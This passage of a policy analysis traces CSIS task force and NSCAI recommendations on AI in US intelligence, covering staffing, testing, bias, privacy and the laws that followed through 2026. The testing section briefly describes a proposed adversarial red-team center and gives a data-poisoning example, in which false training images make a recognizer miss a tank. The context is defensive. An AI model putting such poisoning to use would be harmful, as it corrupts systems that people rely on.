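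The task force's main remedy was more people. It called on the agencies that collect intelligence, particularly the CIA and the NSA, to aim to double the posts devoted to emerging technology by 2023 (R4). It wanted ODNI to ask the White House to give the subject a higher priority (R5), and technology specialists to join the teams that study particular countries (R12). It also wanted a group of case officers, the people who recruit and run spies, to specialize in foreign technology, with the same chance of promotion as their colleagues (R41).

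It gave no starting figure, so an outsider can't tell whether doubling would mean dozens of posts or thousands. The deadline was also tight, because agencies would have had about two years to recruit, clear and train new officers, and the task force itself called the clearance process "disastrously lengthy". Agencies could have met the target sooner by moving people from other subjects, but that would have left fewer people working on those subjects.

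The commission's January draft put more weight on coordination, which it wanted to assign to an executive appointed by the DNI. A coordinator costs very little and can stop two agencies from collecting the same information while another subject goes uncovered. But if the CIA and the NSA have too few people who understand foreign chip factories, coordination won't supply them, so the two proposals would work better together.

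The task force also suggested comparing American technology strategy with rivals' strategies every year (R81). The comparison would cover how an adversary might respond to an American investment, so that an agency didn't spend years on a sensor its target could easily defeat.

### Testing and explanation

Both groups thought agencies would have to keep testing AI after putting it to work. The CSIS task force explained that a system that learns from new data can drift and begin to produce biased or unexpected results. NSCAI warned that a system may meet its requirements when tested but fall short later. Chapter 7 of the commission's report has recommendations on reliability, testing, cooperation between people and AI, leadership, and accountability. The task force covered similar ground in R98, recommending that intelligence agencies adopt the best testing standards they can find in industry,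 research and allied governments.

The task force also proposed a national center where experts would attack AI systems as an adversary might (R97). An adversary could slip false images into the data used to train an image-recognition system, so that it overlooks a certain kind of tank. The center would employ country specialists as well as engineers to make the simulated attacks realistic. According to an AI security firm that the task force interviewed, an enemy might achieve as much just by convincing analysts that their AI was compromised. Credible tests would help prevent that too. The task force wanted the center to be independent, but proposed that ODNI and the Pentagon set it up, and both were trying to get AI into use quickly.

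An analyst who relies on AI also has to explain the result. In R101 the task force asked agencies to agree on standards for explaining AI's part in a report, including which kinds of algorithm they should not use for certain purposes. In R102 it recommended model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it performs poorly. The task force admitted that nobody may be able to trace the reasoning of some of the most sophisticated systems. It warned that agencies might then be unable to use those systems' findings, and would have to choose between a more accurate system and one they can explain.

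The task force worried mainly that AI would give analysts wrong answers because of bias introduced by the people who choose and label the data a model learns from. It proposed a working group to develop ways of documenting and reducing bias (R103). The commission also worried about the people whom AI misjudges. Its chapter on civil liberties cites research in which facial recognition was very accurate for white men and least accurate for women of color. An error of this kind gives a spy agency a bad lead when it is trying to identify a foreign general, but at the American border it could also mean that a traveler is stopped for no reason.

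### Data on Americans

An agency that collects foreign social media posts will inevitably pick up posts by Americans. The CSIS task force argued that the rules on searching and storing this data were written for targeted searches and didn't suit broad searches for patterns. In R100, it asked ODNI's civil liberties office to lead an effort to give agencies access to public data that might include information about Americans. The effort would also identify rules that needed updating and keep any changes consistent with individual rights.

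NSCAI started from the danger that AI poses to individuals by combining many pieces of information, each revealing little, into what the commissioners called a "mosaic" of someone's movements and habits. Private companies hold much of this data, and the government can buy some of it from brokers. The commissioners thought Congress and the courts would have to judge whether the law adequately limits the government's use of such data. They also wanted agencies to enforce strict rules on how much data about Americans they keep and how they search it.

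*AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), gives the commission some credit for recommending mandatory risk and impact assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, and more power for the government's privacy and civil liberties board. The commission also wanted agencies to tell the public more about their use of AI, and people harmed by a decision involving AI to have a way to challenge it. Such challenges would be hard to arrange in intelligence, where people seldom learn that an agency has looked into them.

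EPIC objected mainly that the commission proposed no binding limits on AI for Congress to enact. EPIC argued that governments, companies and civil society had already done much of the groundwork, and that the technology would soon get ahead of the law. The commissioners wrote that they would not try to "draw all of the lines", and proposed a new panel to recommend legal restrictions. An opinion article in The Hill called a panel of this kind "a good first step". But the commission had drafted laws on other subjects itself, so EPIC had good reason to ask why it didn't do so here.

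Others thought the legal foundations were missing. CAIDP (2021), a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy about the draft final report, welcomed the commission's references to democratic values but pointed out that the United States, alone among democracies, had neither a comprehensive federal privacy law nor a data protection agency. Without them, an impact assessment could find a problem that no one had a duty to fix.

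EPIC had also complained, in *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment*, that the commission wrote an earlier report "almost entirely in secret". By the end, the commission had held public sessions and posted drafts. But EPIC said it had sued to get the open meetings and the release of thousands of pages of records, so the meetings and records are weaker evidence of the commission's commitment to openness.

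The demand for binding limits applies even more to the task force than to the commission, because the task force (R100) would leave ODNI's own staff to work out which privacy rules to update. The commission at least wanted an outside auditor and a stronger oversight board.

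## What the government did with the proposals

The CSIS task force reported a week before President Biden took office, and two people who had worked on it joined his administration. Haines became DNI. Kathleen Hicks, whom CSIS lists as the task force's senior adviser until January 2021, became deputy secretary of defense, one of the three officials who would chair the proposed steering committee. The commission's influence was mainly in Congress, where lawmakers cited it by name in bills and speeches. Even so, of the five proposals below, only the steering committee became law in nearly the form the two groups had suggested.

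| Proposal | Outcome | Law and date |
|---|---|---|
| Joint steering committee | Enacted, but only as an option | Defense act for fiscal year 2022 (December 2021) |
| Higher priority for technology intelligence | Partly adopted, mostly through strategies that Congress required | Intelligence acts for fiscal years 2022 (March 2022) and 2026 (December 2025) |
| Chief technology officer for the whole community | Partly adopted, with separate officers in six agencies | Intelligence acts for fiscal years 2023 (December 2022) and 2024 (December 2023) |
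| Technology fund | In a Senate bill in 2025, but not in the final act | None |
| New home for open-source intelligence | No new body by January 2025, and the DNI later lost the power to create one | Intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 (December 2025) |

### The steering committee

The commission proposed the committee in March 2020. Congress put a version into the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, before the task force published its report. That version left the committee to the secretary of defense. In August 2021, House members introduced the *Digital Defense Leadership Act* "to implement certain recommendations" of the commission, with a section on the intelligence community's role in the committee. The bill died in a House committee in January 2023, according to BillTrack50's *Digital Defense Leadership Act* (2021). The defense act for fiscal year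 2022 had already made the change by then.

According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 216*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the secretary of defense and the DNI could now set up the committee together. Its chairs would be the three officials that both groups had named, two from the Pentagon and one from ODNI. The committee could also recommend changes to the guidance for the national intelligence budget. The commission deserves most of the credit, since the House bill named it and the chairs match its proposal. The task force had backed the same committee in R52, but only after Congress had acted on the first version.

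The law says the two leaders "may" set up the committee, so it doesn't require them to. It also set the authority to expire on October 1, 2025.

The commission had similarly influenced the Pentagon's AI offices. In June 2020 Representative James Langevin credited the commission when his subcommittee voted to put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the deputy secretary of defense, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC* (2020). Hicks became deputy secretary in 2021 and that December created the post of chief digital and AI officer, whose office absorbed the center. Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* records that Langevin and Representative Elise Stefanik also won committee approval for 11 amendments based on the commission's recommendations.

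According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, Congress required the secretary of defense to report whether the department would carry out each of the commission's recommendations, and either give a plan or explain why not. The provision did not require a response from the DNI, so it put no such pressure on ODNI or the CIA.

### Intelligence on foreign technology

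Congress made technology intelligence a higher priority in small steps. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2022 required the DNI to write a strategy identifying emerging technologies with serious implications for American security and competitiveness, according to Senator Michael Bennet's office (2022). A December 2023 law encouraged the DNI to lend intelligence staff to the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Under the U.S. Code's *Detail of individuals from intelligence community to Department of Commerce*, these staff should have expertise in countries such as China and Russia and in subjects such as emerging technology and supply chains.

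By January 2025 ODNI also had a new Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a memo to the incoming president from Schmidt's later Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), recommended that the office help compare American and foreign technology regularly. The task force had proposed a similar comparison in R81. SCSP complained that most collection and analysis still went to traditional threats, and asked for some technology and economic subjects to move into the top two tiers of the government's intelligence priorities.

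Congress went further in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes that year's intelligence act. It gave the DNI 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, from collection to distribution. In January 2021 the commission had wanted an executive to coordinate collection on these technologies. The act creates a manager for all collection on China but none for collection on technology.

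The act requires a count of the people at each agency who work on foreign biotechnology threats. The task force proposed doubling the number of posts devoted to emerging technology but did not say how many there were.

The 2023 and 2025 provisions do not mention either group, and rivalry with China gave lawmakers enough reason to want more intelligence on Chinese technology. The two reports may have helped, but Congress could well have passed the same provisions without them.

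### Six chief technology officers

The task force's best-documented influence is on the National Academies' 2022 study, which advised ODNI on science and technology. The National Academies wrote that their key recommendation "echoes" the task force's call for a chief technology officer. They also agreed with many of its other proposals. Because the task force had dealt mostly with internal changes, they focused on the intelligence agencies' links with outside scientists.

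The study proposed a "chief technology and innovation officer" who would report directly to the DNI. The existing director of science and technology ranked lower and was, according to the National Academies, "more coordinator than leader". The new officer would set technical standards and might have some money to spend. But the study rejected a "czar" with strong powers over the agencies, so its officer would be weaker than the one the commission proposed, who would have enforced standards.

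In December 2022 Congress strengthened the existing position of director of science and technology without changing its title. According to the U.S. Code's *Director of Science and Technology*, the director may review the agencies' policies on emerging technology and recommend changes to them and to budgets. The timing is consistent with influence from the task force, the commission and the National Academies, but the law mentions none of them. A 2020 House intelligence bill already had a section changing the director's duties, so lawmakers had taken up the subject before the task force or the commission issued its final report.

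A year later Congress required a chief technology officer at each of six agencies: the CIA, the NSA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. The CIA had already announced in 2021 that it would create such a post. The U.S. Code bars these officers from also serving as chief information officer, chief data officer or principal science officer. The two groups had proposed nearly the opposite, that ODNI's own science director also hold the title. An officer in one agency can speed up the use of new tools there but can't make another agency accept common standards or security approvals.

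The December 2025 act comes closer to what the commission wanted, but only for AI. Congress told the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the DNI, to set standards for testing models. It also required each agency's chief AI officer to adopt a policy to promote sharing code and models with other agencies that use the same kinds of system. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 had already called for chief AI officers in national security agencies.

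### The fund and the open-source center

The technology fund came closest to becoming law in 2025. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 included a "Technology Bridge Fund" of up to $75 million a year, run by the DNI, according to Congress.wiki's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The commission's fund would have had $100 million a year, if the commission meant its $1 billion to be spread over ten years.

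The fund's purpose was narrower than in 2021. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Fund* describes grants, purchases and investments to help small firms and companies new to defense work turn research into prototypes or finished products. The task force had wanted to pay for technology that only intelligence agencies need, which may have no commercial developer to support. The intelligence part of the final act has no section creating the fund.

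Open-source intelligence had many advocates, but the government did not move it to a new organization. In January 2025 SCSP proposed moving the CIA's open-source unit to the DNI, adding at least 100 employees and renaming it the National Open Source Center. The task force had been divided over this option, among others. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of U.S. Intelligence*, an undated opinion article, describes the existing center as still part of the CIA and calls for a new one that would serve every agency.

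The December 2025 act made this option harder by repealing the DNI's power to create new national intelligence centers. The House had tried to limit the same power in its fiscal year 2024 bill, according to *House Report 118-162*. A DNI who agrees with SCSP would now have to persuade Congress to create the center.

### Haines in office and the commission's successor

Haines had left the task force almost six months before it reported, so its final recommendations are not a reliable guide to her plans as DNI. The Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021) still described her as a chair that January, when she was waiting to take office. As DNI until January 2025, she could have adopted many of the recommendations by order, including the innovation role for her deputy. ODNI's technology office probably dates from her time, since SCSP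 called it new in the month she left. The office fits the task force's aims, but almost any response to China's progress in technology would fit them too.

The commission's ideas received more organized follow-up. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, went on to lead SCSP, and Work joined its leadership. But SCSP also drew on the task force. Its 2024 paper, *Intelligence Innovation*, lists two former task force members, Robert Cardillo and Amy Zegart, among the senior advisers. This may help explain why SCSP pressed for an open-source body, which the task force had discussed at length and the commission had not included in its budget.

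The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022) revived the commission's plan for a digital academy. It also proposed a center for economic and technological intelligence and a small unit, sponsored by the DNI, to run pilot projects on problems all the agencies share, such as slow hiring and incompatible systems.

By January 2025 SCSP was urging the new administration to set up a technology advisory council of experts from industry and universities, much like the task force's innovation board. It blamed the slow spread of AI mainly on "self-imposed red tape." Like the commission, SCSP saw rules as the obstacle, but "self-imposed" implies that the agencies choose to keep them, which is closer to the task force's complaint about culture.

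In its 2024 paper, SCSP argued that big changes in US intelligence have usually followed an intelligence failure, a foreign crisis, pressure from Congress or new leadership. In 2021 there was a new DNI and the reports had some supporters in Congress, but there had been no recent disaster like the September 11 attacks, which led Congress to create the DNI's job. This could explain why lawmakers were willing to adjust existing posts but not to pay for a large fund or build a new agency.

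### AI-ready by 2025

Congress took up part of the commission's 2025 target in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2022, which required a plan for an "artificial intelligence digital ecosystem". According to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 834*, the plan had to set up common governance and keep agencies from duplicating each other's AI. The commission probably influenced this requirement, since the House bill based on its work also had a section on a "digital ecosystem".

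In 2022 SCSP described the intelligence community as still "predominantly human-centric", with good technology in some places and unevenly implemented AI strategies. In January 2025, at the start of the target year, SCSP warned that the agencies were "not moving fast enough" and were losing ground to counterparts in China and Israel. This criticism came from people who had helped set the target, but SCSP was also campaigning for more reform, which gave it a reason to stress the failures. Its memo gives no figures on how many analysts used AI or what they gained from it.

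Congress didn't ask for such figures until the end of the target year. The December 2025 act gave ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and three other agencies until mid-September 2026 to start measuring how well they adopt new technology and how it affects their work. They have until December 18, 2026 to brief Congress on the results and suggest changes to the law. The commission had proposed something similar nearly five years earlier, in its January 2021 draft, but the act doesn't mention the commission.

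The figures may also be hard to compare, because each agency can use its own process. No one took the same measurements in 2021, so the figures will show the agencies' current state better than their progress since then.

### A smaller ODNI

Both plans relied on ODNI to lead the agencies, but in 2025 Congress and the administration began shrinking it. In July 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the "needed reforms and restructuring" of ODNI in that year's intelligence bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel OKs FY 2026 Intelligence Authorization Bill*. The next month ODNI announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40 percent. As enacted, the bill required a plan for the office's long-term size and closed its center on weapons proliferation and biosecurity.

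The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for the following year would go further. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published in August, proposed abolishing the intelligence community's chief data officer and its Innovation Unit. The principal deputy DNI, whom the task force had wanted to put in charge of innovation, would keep the job but be retitled deputy DNI.

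A smaller ODNI could work well if agencies adopt technology faster on their own, as some critics of innovation offices expect. But it would help less with incompatible data and repeated security reviews, which no agency can fix alone.

The same bill would create a fellowship for intelligence officers to work at technology companies and bring the experience back. This would revive one of the task force's smaller ideas, a proposal for one-year placements (R63). The committee named the fellowship after Ben Sasse, a former senator, and credits neither the task force nor the commission in its summary.

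The bill would also give ODNI more responsibility for AI while removing other posts. The chief AI officer would review how agencies label intelligence that AI has written or altered, which is close to the task force's request for standards on explaining AI's part in a report (R101). The DNI would have to set policy for AI agents, review the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks, and tell Congress about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The bill would ban models that have produced sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless the provider fixes the model or the agencies add safeguards. These rules would come closer to the binding limits EPIC had asked for than anything in the 2021 reports, but they would leave most everyday uses of AI to the agencies' own policies.
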